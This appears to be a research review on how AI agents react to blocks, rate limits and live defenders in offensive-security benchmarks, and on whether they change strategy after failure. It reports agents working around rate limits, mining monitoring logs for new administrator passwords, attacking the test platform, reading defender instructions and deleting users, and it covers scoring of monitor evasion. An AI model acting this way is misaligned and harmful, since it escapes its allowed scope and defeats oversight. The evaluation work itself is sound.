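*CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much fixed defences can reduce agents' success. In its 128 tasks, an agent starts with limited access to a compromised machine and must set up access that survives events such as a restart or the loss of its original password. The study ran five agents on these tasks with security controls off and again with them on. The controls were fixed rules, such as refusing software without a valid signature, and no person or agent was watching. With the controls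 on, success rates fell by 13 to 30 percentage points, and each agent lost between two-thirds and three-quarters of its successes. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, went from 52 completed tasks to 17. The ranking of the agents barely changed.

These controls do refuse actions, so the agents received detection signals even without a live defender. Chen and colleagues report that agents often mistook a policy refusal for an ordinary command error and mostly repeated the blocked command with small changes. The paper gives no counts, but this observation is better evidence about adaptation than the fall in scores.

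A defender can also stop an attacker by making the network unusable. The testers told the MHBench defenders to keep services running, but on the 30-host network the successful placements left every server unreachable. The attacker captured nothing, but legitimate users would presumably have been shut out too, and the flag count includes no penalty for that.

Attack-and-defence contests include an active defender. Two teams receive identical vulnerable machines, and each defends its own while attacking the other's. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 such matches, which gave 46 team results. Each team had one attacking and one defending agent, all running Claude Sonnet 4, and a match lasted 15 minutes. Defenders fixed at least one weakness in 54.3% of cases. The figure fell to 23.9% when the service also had to stay fully available, and to 15.2%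 when the attacker also had to be kept out. Attackers got in 28.3% of the time, so defenders had the higher success rate only if the damage they did to their own services is not counted.

The contests had the same inference problem. For a few failed attacks, Balassone and colleagues could not tell whether the attacker had missed the weakness, exploited it incorrectly, run into a successful defence or done nothing. The attacker could have adapted to a defence only if it had run into one. Hack The Box, which hosted the matches, has since closed that platform, so nobody can rerun the matches there.

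### What the attacker did after a block

The trajectories from *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* are more informative than its scores. On the military network, with Opus defending, the attacker's activity produced 4,157 alerts in 32 minutes. The defender took another 16 minutes to block the attacker's address on the firewalls and mail servers. The attacker then spent about six hours trying four kinds of workaround and wrote two small tools. One workaround partly got past the block, but the attacker never found a valid password, and the testers ended the session when it stopped making progress.

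The two runs do not show adaptation to monitoring in the strict sense, in which a block has a different effect from an ordinary fault. In the run against alias2-mini, the defender never detected the attacker, yet the paper counts six kinds of workaround and two custom tools, the same number of tools as in the other run. The network did limit repeated login attempts, so the attacker still faced some automatic blocks. By these counts, though, an attacker that a defender had caught behaved much like one that was merely stuck.

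In the enterprise run, the Opus defender changed every password in the domain, but the monitoring system recorded the commands it used to do so. The attacker got into the monitoring system, found a new administrator password in the logs and used it. Without the defender, that password wouldn't have existed. But the attacker had also gone through the monitoring tools in the undefended session, using factory passwords that nobody had changed in either session. It may have realized that someone had changed the domain passwords and searched for the new ones, or it may have followed its usual route and come across one.

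A similar doubt applies to the small MHBench network. When a chokepoint defender secured one web server, the attacker entered through another with the same weakness. Without a defender, the attacker had used both servers, so it probably would have tried the second one anyway.

The attacker's instructions also make its response to detection harder to interpret. It was to change its approach when a technique failed, and to lie dormant for two or three days if it had good reason to think it had been detected. An MHBench session lasted one hour, so an agent that went dormant would have scored badly. The agent was also supposed to consult the operator when it saw signs of detection. In long sessions it sometimes paused for instructions, and the operator replied "continue". Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues leave the frequency and effect of these interventions to future work. If any of the pauses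 followed a sign of detection, the operator overrode the agent's decision to stop.

Some of the clearest responses to a block appeared during development. Attackers that could not reach their targets instead attacked the management network, the defender's machine and the platform that hosted the range. In one experiment, the attacker and defender shared a host, and the attacker read the defender's instructions, which contained administrator passwords. The testers then declared the surrounding systems off limits and moved the two agents to separate machines. These changes were sensible, since an attacker that takes over the test platform ruins the test, but the later runs therefore show how the agent behaves when its instructions rule out some of the responses it had previously chosen.

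The attacker was also noisy. Despite instructions to work slowly and quietly, it scanned widely and guessed passwords in bulk, including 6,192 login attempts on the enterprise network. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say their evaluation therefore probably overestimates how well the defenders detect attackers, and they leave open whether prompting alone can make an agent realistically quiet. Noise does help a study of adaptation, because an attacker that gets caught receives detection signals. But these results may not carry over to an attacker that a defender notices late or only suspects.

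### Simulators and a live network

Researchers pitted automated attackers against automated defenders well before language-model agents could do this work. In simulators such as CybORG and CyberBattleSim, agents learn by reinforcement, with training that rewards actions leading to good outcomes. Some projects train both sides together, and the defenders become better at withstanding sophisticated attacks, but through training rather than adaptation within an episode. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues object that the simulated agents choose from a fixed set of abstract moves on networks of at most a few dozen nodes, which does not transfer to real infrastructure. Simulators do make it easier to repeat an episode many times, which none of the studies on realistic networks has done for its live defender.

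*Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, in two scenarios on a live Windows network with endpoint protection but no active defender. In some runs the agent followed an expert's plan, in others it wrote its own plan, and in others it had no guidance beyond the objective. A second instance of the same model judged whether each task was complete. Three models completed all nine tasks of the expert's plan in the easier scenario. Without guidance, the best run in that scenario completed 16 of the 20 tasks it had set itself. The paper reports only the best of several runs for each combination, so these figures are upper bounds.

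Their logs contain many examples of agents responding to failure, often poorly. Some agents got stuck in long loops, making only superficial changes between attempts and failing the same way each time. One agent used about 260,000 tokens on 15 failed attempts at a single task. Other agents did change course. In one run, Opus 4.5 could not obtain the administrator's credentials, so it reached the protected file by another path.

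Most of the failures that Mamun and colleagues describe were technical, such as badly formed commands, missing downloads and timeouts. The endpoint protection could have supplied detection signals, but the first task in the expert's plan for the easier scenario was to switch it off. The logs are therefore better evidence about error recovery than about adaptation to monitoring. As a next step, Mamun and colleagues propose measuring which of the agents' actions would raise alerts.

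A network described as "defended" may not respond to attacks. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes a test in which models attacked a defended network and the consulting firm Booz Allen scored their progress from security logs and intrusion sensors. Sensors can provide reliable scores, but if they only record the attack, they give the agent nothing to adapt to.

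### A harder test or a comparable one

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that defended ranges will stay difficult as AI improves, because attackers and defenders draw on the same models. A better model that strengthens the attacker can also run the defence, so nobody has to redesign the range. This remains a prediction, though an attractive one given how quickly models have exhausted fixed tests. Opus 4.6 was the only attacker in the defended runs, and the study does not follow both sides through a new generation of models.

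Some evidence suggests that attackers and defenders do not gain equally from AI. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) compared models on Cybench's attack puzzles and on a set of defensive investigations, where the model searches security logs to reconstruct an intrusion. Raising the spending limit from $0.80 to $2.10 per puzzle increased DeepSeek V4 Flash's attack score from 76.1% to 86.4%. On defence, doubling the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 increased its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. The models also ranked differently on the two tasks. GPT-5.5 led on attack with 94.1% but scored 81.0% on defence, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 76.2% on attack and 93.9% on defence. The defensive questions are old and public, so models may remember some answers, and investigating a past intrusion differs from stopping a live one. Even so, a model that is better at attack does not seem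 to be equally better at defence. Practical constraints also matter. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* argues that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers.

If attackers and defenders improve together, the test stays hard, but its scores become difficult to compare over time. If this year's attacker scores 0.4 against this year's defender, and next year's attacker scores 0.4 against next year's defender, both sides may have improved greatly or neither may have changed. An undefended range such as The Last Ones avoids this problem because every model attacks the same network.

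Keeping one defender model and its instructions fixed would restore much of the comparability, but later attackers might eventually beat that defender every time, and the test would then stop distinguishing between them, as the others did. A fixed defender's behavior also varies between runs. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that this variation calls for statistical evaluation rather than single runs. The defender need not make repeated runs expensive, since the host manager cost $1.31 to $6.41 per session on MHBench.

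A very strong defender also makes adaptation harder to measure. If it secures every host before the attacker gains a foothold, the trajectory contains little besides failed attempts to get in. The enterprise run against Opus, in which the attacker got in and lost its passwords but carried on, provides more evidence of how an agent responds to a defender than all the MHBench sessions that ended with no flags.

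## How is stealth scored, and does the score show a change after a block?

A count of captured flags does not penalise noise, so testers who want to measure an agent's stealth also have to score how it reached its result. *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) had three language models read the full record of each run and judge whether a skilled security tester would have worked that way. Most of the scoring concerns how an agent behaves before anything has reacted to it, with a small part covering how it behaves afterwards.

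### Tasks built from real mistakes

Dawson and Wood, security researchers who have run agents against live targets, began with 11 incidents from bug-bounty work, in which companies pay outsiders to find and report weaknesses. In one, an agent found a working access key for a company's service and pasted it into a file upload to that same service. This put the key in the company's own logs, and within hours the key no longer worked.

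From these incidents they built 14 tasks. Each is a small web application with a weakness and a hidden flag, and each has at least one careful route to the flag and one reckless route. The agent gets a command line, a tool for writing down its thoughts, and up to 50 turns. It can fail on stealth in six ways, which Dawson and Wood call dimensions:

- leaking passwords or keys that it has found
- destroying or altering the target's data
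- setting off defences, or failing to adjust once they respond
- leaving marks in the target's records that identify the tester
- mixing its private working notes into reports
- doing much more than the objective requires

Several of these concern avoiding harm as much as avoiding notice. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained the flag by changing an existing administrator's account, then deleted all five users in the directory. Arcee's Trinity Large Thinking demonstrated the same weakness without altering any existing account. Deleting the users would be bad testing even if nobody noticed, though somebody presumably would.

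Also, the judges score stealth by reading the record afterwards and forming an opinion of the agent's methods. No security software in these tasks determines whether the agent has gone unnoticed. Dawson and Wood leave a comparison with real detection software to future work.

### Three scores from the same runs

The judges are GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3. Each receives the complete trajectory and a description of what counts as failure in that task, then returns a pass or fail verdict and a stealth score between 0 and 1. A run is clean if at least two judges pass it, and its panel score is the average of the three stealth scores.

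For run $i$, let $x_i = 1$ if the agent solved the task and 0 if not, let $c_i = 1$ if the run was clean and 0 if not, and let $m_i$ be the panel score. Over $N$ valid runs,

$$\text{safe success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i x_i c_i, \qquad \text{reckless solve rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i x_i (1 - c_i),$$

$$\text{Stealth@Solve} = \frac{\sum_i x_i m_i}{\sum_i x_i}.$$

Every solved run is either clean or reckless, so the safe success rate and the reckless solve rate add up to the ordinary solve rate. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, solved 95 of its 117 valid runs, 63 cleanly and 32 recklessly. Its safe success rate of 53.8% and reckless solve rate of 27.4% add up to its solve rate of 81.2%.

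The 22 runs that Opus did not solve lower its safe success rate, no matter how stealthy it was in them. Stealth@Solve is the average panel score over only the runs the agent solved.

### Results by model and by task

Dawson and Wood planned 560 runs, with each of eight models making five passes through 14 tasks. Errors at the companies serving the models invalidated some runs, so Dawson and Wood ran extra passes and kept all 771 valid runs.

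| Model | Valid runs | Solved | Safe success | Reckless solves | Stealth@Solve | Safe success, all tasks weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 117 | 95 | 53.8% | 27.4% | 0.656 | 45.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 99 | 91 | 52.5% | 39.4% | 0.578 | 43.7% |
| GLM 5.2 | 119 | 103 | 50.4% | 36.1% | 0.558 | 42.9% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 112 | 73 | 41.1% | 24.1% | 0.611 | 34.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 70 | 33 | 40.0% | 7.1% | 0.822 | 40.0% |
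| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 | 41 | 35.7% | 22.9% | 0.601 | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69 | 44 | 34.8% | 29.0% | 0.540 | 34.3% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 115 | 47 | 34.8% | 6.1% | 0.843 | 29.5% |

No model exceeded 54% safe success, but the remaining runs include unsolved ones as well as reckless ones. Opus was reckless in 32 runs and unsuccessful in 22, while Trinity had 7 reckless solves and 68 runs in which it never found the flag. Dawson and Wood count unsolved runs as failures of stealth, so they overstate the problem when they conclude that even the best model fails to operate stealthily in nearly half its runs.

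The last column of the table weights each task equally, which matters because the extra passes were not spread evenly. Opus has 10 runs on each of the tasks where it did well, but 5 to 9 on the seven tasks where it never succeeded cleanly. With equal weights, its safe success rate falls from 53.8% to 45.0%, and its lead over Nemotron 3 Ultra shrinks from almost 14 points to 5. Dawson and Wood argue that unequal numbers of runs do no harm, since each model's rates are computed over its own total. That would be right if every model's runs covered the tasks in the same proportions, but they do not.

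Trinity and Nemotron have by far the best Stealth@Solve. Dawson and Wood suggest that these models avoid reckless actions partly by avoiding difficult ones. A simpler explanation is that they mostly solved tasks where the obvious route is also the careful one. Of Trinity's 47 solves, 33 were clean solves of four tasks, and the eight models' combined safe success rate was above 80% on each of those tasks.

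Whether a run ends in a clean solve depends more on the task than on the model. On one task, every run by every model was a clean solve. On another, agents found the flag 70.4% of the time, but the panel failed all of those solves. On four tasks, no model had a clean solve.

GPT-5.6 Sol's low position deserves little weight, because its reasoning had to be switched off for it to use tools properly in the test set-up. The table also omits Claude Opus 5, which refused every task, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which failed before its first step in 87% of runs. Dawson and Wood reasonably chose not to pressure models into cooperating, so the results describe only models that would attack the target without pressure.

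### How reliable are the judges?

The three judges reached the same verdict on 677 of the 770 runs that all of them assessed, or 87.9%, and split two to one on the other 93. Some of that agreement would arise by chance. A statistic called Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the share of pairs of verdicts that match and $P_e$ is the share that would match if each judge passed and failed runs at random, at the panel's overall rates. Here $P_o$ is about 0.92 and $P_e$ about 0.52, and Dawson and Wood report a kappa of 0.834. A kappa of 0 would mean no more agreement than chance and 1 would mean perfect agreement, so this is high.

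Agreement among the three judge models shows that they are consistent, but not that they are right, because models with similar training could share the same mistaken idea of what a defender would notice. Dawson and Wood acknowledge this and have not yet compared the verdicts with those of human experts. One way to check the judges is to give them runs whose correct labels are known. Harbor, the framework Dawson and Wood used to run the panel, hosts 1,000 agent runs labelled for cheating and refusals. A similar set labelled for stealth would show how often the panel passes a careless run or fails a careful one.

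All three judges also took the test as agents. They were not told whose run they were reading, and the results show no obvious favouritism, since two of them placed second and third and the other tied for last. A majority vote decided each verdict, so no judge could settle its own result alone.

The overall kappa probably overstates how well the judges agree on the hardest cases. When nearly every solve of one task is clean and every solve of another is reckless, judges can agree on both without making fine distinctions. Dawson and Wood report that split verdicts typically involved borderline scanning, such as an agent working through a list of addresses at a moderate pace. Deciding whether an agent slowed down enough after a warning requires the same kind of judgement, and there is no separate agreement figure for it.

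### What happened after a rate limit

In StealthBench, the dimension relevant to adaptation is whether the agent sets off defences. Many servers limit how many requests a client may send in a given time and refuse any beyond that. This rate limit is an automatic detection signal. An agent can fail the dimension by scanning too fast, by sending requests in a pattern that a defensive filter recognises, or by not adapting after a block. All three lead to the same failing verdict, although only the last concerns adaptation.

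This dimension comes from one of the 11 original incidents. Dawson and Wood describe the careful and reckless routes for eight of their 14 tasks. The routes differ in how the agent responds to rate-limit signals in only one of those eight, proxy-backoff. The planned five passes would have given 40 runs of this task, but there were 42, unevenly distributed, with seven each for Opus and Qwen and one for Kimi K3. Agents found the flag in nine of the 42 runs, and the panel gave all nine a failing grade.

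The safe success rate of zero across eight models isn't decisive, because it rests on only nine solves. If the true share of clean solves on this task were a quarter, a set of nine would still include none about 8% of the time. The score also doesn't show whether agents changed their behavior in the other 33 runs, which ended without a solve. An agent that hit the limit, slowed down sensibly and ran out of turns counts the same as one that continued at full speed and failed.

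The test software also stopped any command that ran for more than 30 seconds. Some of the rate limits required a 60-second wait, so an agent that tried to wait in a single command would have been interrupted halfway. Dawson and Wood point out that the careful route involves no waiting, but they accept that once an agent had taken a wrong route, the 30-second limit made backing off awkward and may have encouraged it to look for a workaround.

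Two other tasks sent rate-limit signals in at least some runs, so the evidence is a little broader than proxy-backoff. In one of them, staff-directory, agents had clean solves in 33 of 57 runs. The published rates don't separate clean solves in which the agent met a limit and responded well from those in which it never triggered one.

The written reasoning is more informative. Dawson and Wood picked out eight reckless solves in which the agent had recorded its thoughts, and three of these involved rate limits:

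- GLM 5.2 worked out that it could get past the limit, and took this as a reason to scale up from a small demonstration to hundreds of operations.
- Opus 4.8 told itself repeatedly to be careful, but what it meant was not wasting its remaining requests while it tried further workarounds.
- GPT-5.6 Sol treated the limit as something new to attack, and changed its method while the block was still in force.

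All three agents recognised that they had hit a rate limit, whereas the agents in Chen and colleagues' study often mistook a policy refusal for an ordinary error. This may be because a rate-limit message is much more explicit. The three agents also appear to have changed their plans because of the limit, which makes this a form of adaptation to monitoring, though an unwelcome one.

On StealthBench, however, an agent that works around a rate limit fails, and so does an agent that ignores it. The only adaptation that gets credit is backing off. That makes sense for a tester who wants well-behaved agents. But a low score doesn't show whether a model never responds to signals or responds to them quickly and aggressively, which a network defender would want to know.

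Three examples can't show how common either pattern is. Dawson and Wood chose them for their rich reasoning, and warn that what an agent writes down may be incomplete or composed after the fact. More runs would cost about $0.45 each, including the judges' fees. The existing trajectories are public and include a time for every action, so other researchers could record what each agent did after its first refusal. Dawson and Wood hope to move from one verdict per run to a score for each action.

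### What a neutral prompt measures

The agents received short instructions to act as a security tester, investigate the service, demonstrate any weakness and recover the flag. The prompt did not mention stealth, because Dawson and Wood wanted to see what agents do by default.

StealthBench therefore tests propensity, and a low score does not show that a model is unable to work discreetly. The model may have had no reason to hide, just as a person hired to test a company's website with the owner's knowledge often doesn't try to.

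Some results suggest that inability doesn't explain every failure to solve a task cleanly. Opus 4.8 solved one task cleanly in 6 of 10 runs, so it evidently had the skill in the other four runs as well. On the same task, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that it might avoid destructive changes, obtained the flag harmlessly, and then unnecessarily altered an existing project. There is no such evidence for the four tasks that no model ever solved cleanly, so inability remains possible there.

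To settle this, testers would have to rerun the same tasks with an instruction to stay unnoticed, which this benchmark did not include. The instruction might not help much. Dawson and Wood say that agents in the original incidents made such mistakes even when told not to, and the attackers in the defended ranges stayed noisy despite orders to be quiet. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also distinguishes instructed from uninstructed evasion, noting that its evidence of the model evading monitors comes largely from tests that instructed it to.

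### Irregular's results for two OpenAI models

Irregular describes its Evasion challenges as tasks that a model must complete while avoiding detection by monitoring systems, such as endpoint protection. They are part of Atomic Challenges, a set of 22 short exercises that also covers simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting software flaws. Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on this set and on two larger suites.

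| Suite | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, challenges solved | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic: Network Attack Simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: Vulnerability Research and Exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: Evasion | 51% | 52% |

FrontierCyber sets models against real software and devices, such as databases and phones, with no planted weakness. A challenge counts as solved when the model obtains a hidden flag, regardless of any alarms it would have raised. Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges as Sol, which is evidence about breaking into systems but not about stealth. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* mentions "detection pressure", where a model has to avoid triggering specified alerts or rate limits, only as something the company could add.

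CyScenarioBench comes closer to measuring a change after a block. Its long attack scenarios take place in simulated organisations, with monitoring tools that respond to what the attacker does, according to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*. The same document says the fullest scenarios measure adaptation and recovery, among other things. Models have improved quickly on the benchmark. GPT-5.2-Codex completed none of the scenarios, according to Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, while Astra succeeded at least once on 9 of 10.

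Some of that improvement may well come from handling defenders better, but it could equally come from better planning, which would leave the agent with fewer alarms to handle. Irregular records several kinds of failure in these scenarios, including dead-end plans and poor troubleshooting, but publishes only a single average success rate for the two models, which would rise in either case.

A more detailed scale exists, although it rates scenarios and not models. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* sets out a method for judging how hard each step of a scenario would be for a person. One of its six categories is operational security, which includes "adapting in real time" along with evading defences, covering tracks and staying disciplined. If a step draws on $n$ categories with difficulties $c_1, \dots, c_n$, its difficulty is

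$$\ln\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{c_i} - (n-1)\right).$$

The hardest category dominates this sum. A step rated 3.0 for writing an exploit and 1.9 for operational security scores 3.2 overall, so the need for stealth adds only 0.2. In Irregular's worked example, which follows the methods of a Russian espionage group, stealth made almost no difference to the scores of the two hardest steps. A model could presumably do well on a scenario like that without being good at stealth, let alone at recovering after an alarm. Scores for each step would show this, but they still wouldn't isolate adaptation, which shares a category with three other skills.

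### Why did Evasion stay flat?

The published figures rule out some explanations for why Astra did not improve on Evasion. Astra improved on everything else, so it was not simply a weak model. It scored 52% on Evasion, so it still had plenty of room to improve there, unlike in the other two Atomic domains, where it reached 100%.

There is less evidence beyond that. Astra may really be no better than Sol at avoiding detection, perhaps because its training rewarded finding flaws and did little to improve concealment. This is the most natural reading, and it fits two earlier reports from Irregular. *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* and *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* each named operational security as a limitation of the model tested.

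The scores are imprecise, however. Sol scored 56% on Evasion in that earlier report and 51% in the later one, a larger difference than the one point between the two models. Sol's scores in the other Atomic domains were also lower the second time, by four and six points, so something in the set-up may have changed. Variation of this size could easily hide a modest real improvement or decline.

The average can also stay the same while results on individual challenges change. Astra solved 20 of the 22 Atomic Challenges at least once. It never failed in the other two domains, so the two it never solved must be Evasion challenges. Sol had solved all 22 at least once in the earlier report. If the challenges were the same, Astra never solved two that Sol had solved, and must have done better on others to reach the same average. If there were six Evasion challenges, for example, Astra would have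 needed to average 78% on the other four. Irregular does not give the number of Evasion challenges or the result for each one. Those results would show whether Astra is uniformly mediocre at evasion or good at most of it and stuck on a particular obstacle.

A model's willingness to attempt the challenges could also affect its score. Irregular tested Sol without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, to find out what it could do. The report on Astra does not describe its safeguards. If Astra refused some Evasion challenges, or put less effort into them, its score would drop even if it were just as skilled. A count of refusals would help show whether this happened.

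None of these explanations involves adaptation, and the Evasion score is not designed to measure it. Irregular writes that Network Attack Simulation tests how a model reacts to changing circumstances, "unlike" the Evasion challenges. Astra scored 100% in Network Attack Simulation, but circumstances on a network can change without a defender's involvement. A model that fails an Evasion challenge may have triggered an alarm with its first command and never known, or it may have received a warning and responded badly. Irregular's reports do not state whether an agent learns of a detection during a challenge or whether the attempt ends at that point.

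## How do tests separate a change of strategy from another try?

An agent that fails and then succeeds has not necessarily changed its strategy. If the office agent gets its figures ten minutes after a refusal, it may have revised its plan because of the refusal. It may also have repeated its request until a temporary fault cleared, or used a fallback it had planned from the start.

Most work on separating a change of strategy from another try uses harmless tasks, such as fixing code, moving blocks with a robot arm or looking up retail orders. Nobody monitors the agents in these tests, so the results are not direct evidence about whether agents adapt to monitoring. But several include controls that the cyber tests lack.

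### Luck and repetition

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p = 0.2$, an agent has a 74% chance of at least one success in six attempts, so it can recover from most failures without learning anything from them.

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, measured how much of the apparent benefit of feedback is this kind of luck. Three small code-writing models attempted 378 short programming tasks, with up to eight retries on each one they failed. In the blind resampling condition, the model received only the original task again. In the other conditions, it also saw its failed program, along with either only a notice that the program was wrong, the test results, or the test results and an instruction to diagnose the fault first.

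The smallest model solved 56.6% of the tasks at the first attempt and 68.8% after retries with test results. Blind resampling reached 74.9%, so the improvement with test results doesn't show that the model learned from feedback. The largest model scored about the same in all four conditions. Test results didn't help measurably more than the bare notice at any model size.

Copying may explain the harm. A model that saw its failed program produced a near-copy in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% under blind resampling. The harm shrank as the models got better, so it may be absent in the much stronger agents that attack cyber ranges. Tests still need a blind control, whatever the model. *VRL-Bench* (2026) applied a similar control to agents that operate web pages, and none of three methods for learning from failure beat plain retrying in all six settings.

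Repetition is sometimes easier to recognise than luck. FutureSearch's *Deep Research* (2025) describes an early research agent from Perplexity that ran variants of the same search six times. *TIDE* (2026) proposes measuring such behaviour with a loop ratio, the share of an agent's actions spent repeating a cycle without progress. Returning to an earlier state once does not count against the agent, because the agent may be backtracking to try another path.

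An automatic count can fail to detect that a change is only cosmetic. In *Seq@K* (2026), annotators judged whether each revised answer did what the feedback asked. In one example, the model should have declined an off-topic question about painting. Instead, it kept answering it in each revision and changed only which side job it recommended.

Repetition also doesn't prove that a model overlooked the failure. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found that small models became more likely to issue a command after seeing it fail, with the probability rising from 0.06 to 0.54. Most of the effect came from the exact text of the failed command being in the context, and telling the models not to repeat it made no difference. The agents that Chen and colleagues saw repeating blocked commands were much larger, but some may also have been copying recent text rather than misreading the refusal.

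### A response to the failure, or to any advice

Even when feedback clearly beats blind retrying, the details of the failure may not matter. Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, had a model write programs for a simulated robot arm that lifts and stacks cubes. They collected 252 failed first attempts and gave the model up to five retries, resetting the scene each time. The model recovered from 68.3% of the failures with blind resampling, and from 85.3% with short instructions matched to the failure, such as to grasp the object before lifting it.

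Instructions written for a different failure worked just as well, at 86.1%, and so did one fixed set of instructions for each task. A difference of about six points either way can't be ruled out. In a separate experiment, Aphale and Singh gave the fixed instructions before the first attempt, so they could not be a response to a failure. Overall success was 92.4%, compared with 89.6% for instructions chosen after each failure, a gap that chance could explain. The model seems to have benefited from good general advice, whether or not it came after a failure.

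Tests also need to control for the history before a setback. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) gave search agents a ready-made record of earlier work and measured how often they then switched strategy. A Qwen model switched every time with no history, 87% of the time with a history of neutral searches, and 23.5% of the time with a history of dead ends. Because the neutral history reduced switching much less, a longer context explains little of the drop. An agent that keeps its strategy after being blocked late in a long episode may therefore be responding to earlier failures.

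### Carrying out a strategy and revising it

*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracks how an agent's approach develops over hours of work, which none of the studies above does. It uses 1,338 trajectories from PostTrainBench, where an agent has ten hours to improve a small language model by training it further. The trajectories cover seven target benchmarks, four models to train and three agent programs: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and OpenCode.

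One study defined a strategy by the training algorithm, the source of the data and the sequence of training stages. It counted everything else, such as learning rates, data formatting and bug fixes, as execution. A trajectory's switch rate is the fraction of consecutive pairs of training experiments in which the strategy changes, or $c/(T-1)$ for $c$ changes across $T$ experiments.

An experiment counts only if a command started updating the model. An agent that discusses a new strategy, or even writes a script for it, has not switched until it launches the training. Scripts and a language model assigned the labels, and the authors reviewed those labels.

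The agents repaired faults, completed the training process and raised the average score on every benchmark, but they changed strategy in only 74 of 3,557 pairs of consecutive experiments (2.1%). Lim and colleagues call this "strategy lock-in". The initial choice depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually began by updating all the model's weights on example answers, whereas Codex CLI usually began by training a small add-on, which takes fewer computing resources. This difference held for every combination of benchmark and model.

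The 2.1% figure is probably somewhat low, because Lim and colleagues could identify the data source in only 1,401 of the pairs, and 38 of the 74 changes were changes of data source. If the data source changed equally often in the other pairs, the overall rate would still be low, at a little under 4%.

An agent whose first strategy is the best one has no reason to leave it, so a low switch rate isn't necessarily a fault. The paper describes five changes of algorithm in detail. Four helped, though some only slightly or on very small samples, and one did harm. The results on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, are stronger evidence of a fault, because scores stayed close to zero while Claude Code changed strategy in only 10.6% of pairs and the other two agents in 2.5% or less.

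### Three attempts to unlock the strategy

Lim and colleagues then tried to get an agent, Claude Opus 4.6, to revise its strategy for training a single small model. They first gave it experience in the form of an experiment journal, a library of training know-how and a second agent that diagnosed results. Its execution improved, closing 75.1% of the gap between the untrained model and the developer's finished version, compared with 48.6% without this help.

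The main agent did not change its strategy in the three trajectories examined for this. It adopted all 22 of the second agent's suggestions about execution but none of the 21 about strategy. Some of those 21 were repeats. On a programming benchmark, the second agent recommended reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards rather than example answers, in 11 of 14 rounds. The main agent wrote scripts for reinforcement learning but never launched them.

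More computation also did little. On school-level mathematics, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and on AIME about 14 million extra tokens yielded one more solved problem. This evidence is weaker because Lim and colleagues tracked token use within their existing runs and did not vary the budget separately.

Human guidance had a larger effect, but its timing mattered. When a reviewer redirected the AIME plan to reinforcement learning before training began, the agent carried out the new strategy competently but then kept using it even after its scores had fallen. To test guidance partway through, the researchers took one completed trajectory per benchmark and started new branches from a midpoint.

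| Continuation from the same point | School mathematics | Programming | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own, as recorded | 47.76% | 52.0% | 0 of 30 |
| Told to reconsider its strategy | 48.0% | 31.7% | 1 of 30 |
| Told to switch to a named strategy | 65.20% | 62.8% | 2 of 30 |

Lim and colleagues told some agents to reconsider, and all of them kept training on example answers. Agents told to switch did so and scored higher, so the agents could carry out a better strategy but did not choose one without being told to. In monitoring terms, this looks more like a shortfall in propensity than in capability, though recognising which strategy to try is also a skill.

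Branching is a strong design because the runs share everything up to the split, so the new message is the only planned difference. But in this study, each branch ran only once. The researchers also chose the branch points and alternative strategies after the original trajectories had finished, so the gains of up to 17.44 points partly reflect hindsight.

The results may not carry over to newer models. Lim and colleagues chose Opus 4.6 because other models, including Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, gave erratic results in preliminary runs or trained on the test data. Agent design can also affect the results. *TrainExplorer* (2026) describes a system that counters lock-in by first collecting candidate strategies from the scientific literature. The system scored 7.32 points higher on PostTrainBench than Claude Code running the same model. Such a system may switch often because its plan already contains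 the alternatives, in which case a high switch rate would be poor evidence that it revised its strategy.

### Changing conditions in the grid game

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's grid game changes the conditions an agent works in, whereas PostTrainBench only gives it reasons to change course. In the game, the weather shifts, the player is suddenly relocated, and "rule tiles" have effects that the player must discover by experiment. An interaction may produce a key, a hazard or nothing, depending partly on how much energy the player has. The player sees some squares incorrectly, and hazards spread. After 100 steps, the player's actions become less reliable or use more resources.

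The table shows how often each model escaped with every disturbance active, over 50 games per grid size.

| Model | 6×6 grid | 8×8 grid | 10×10 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

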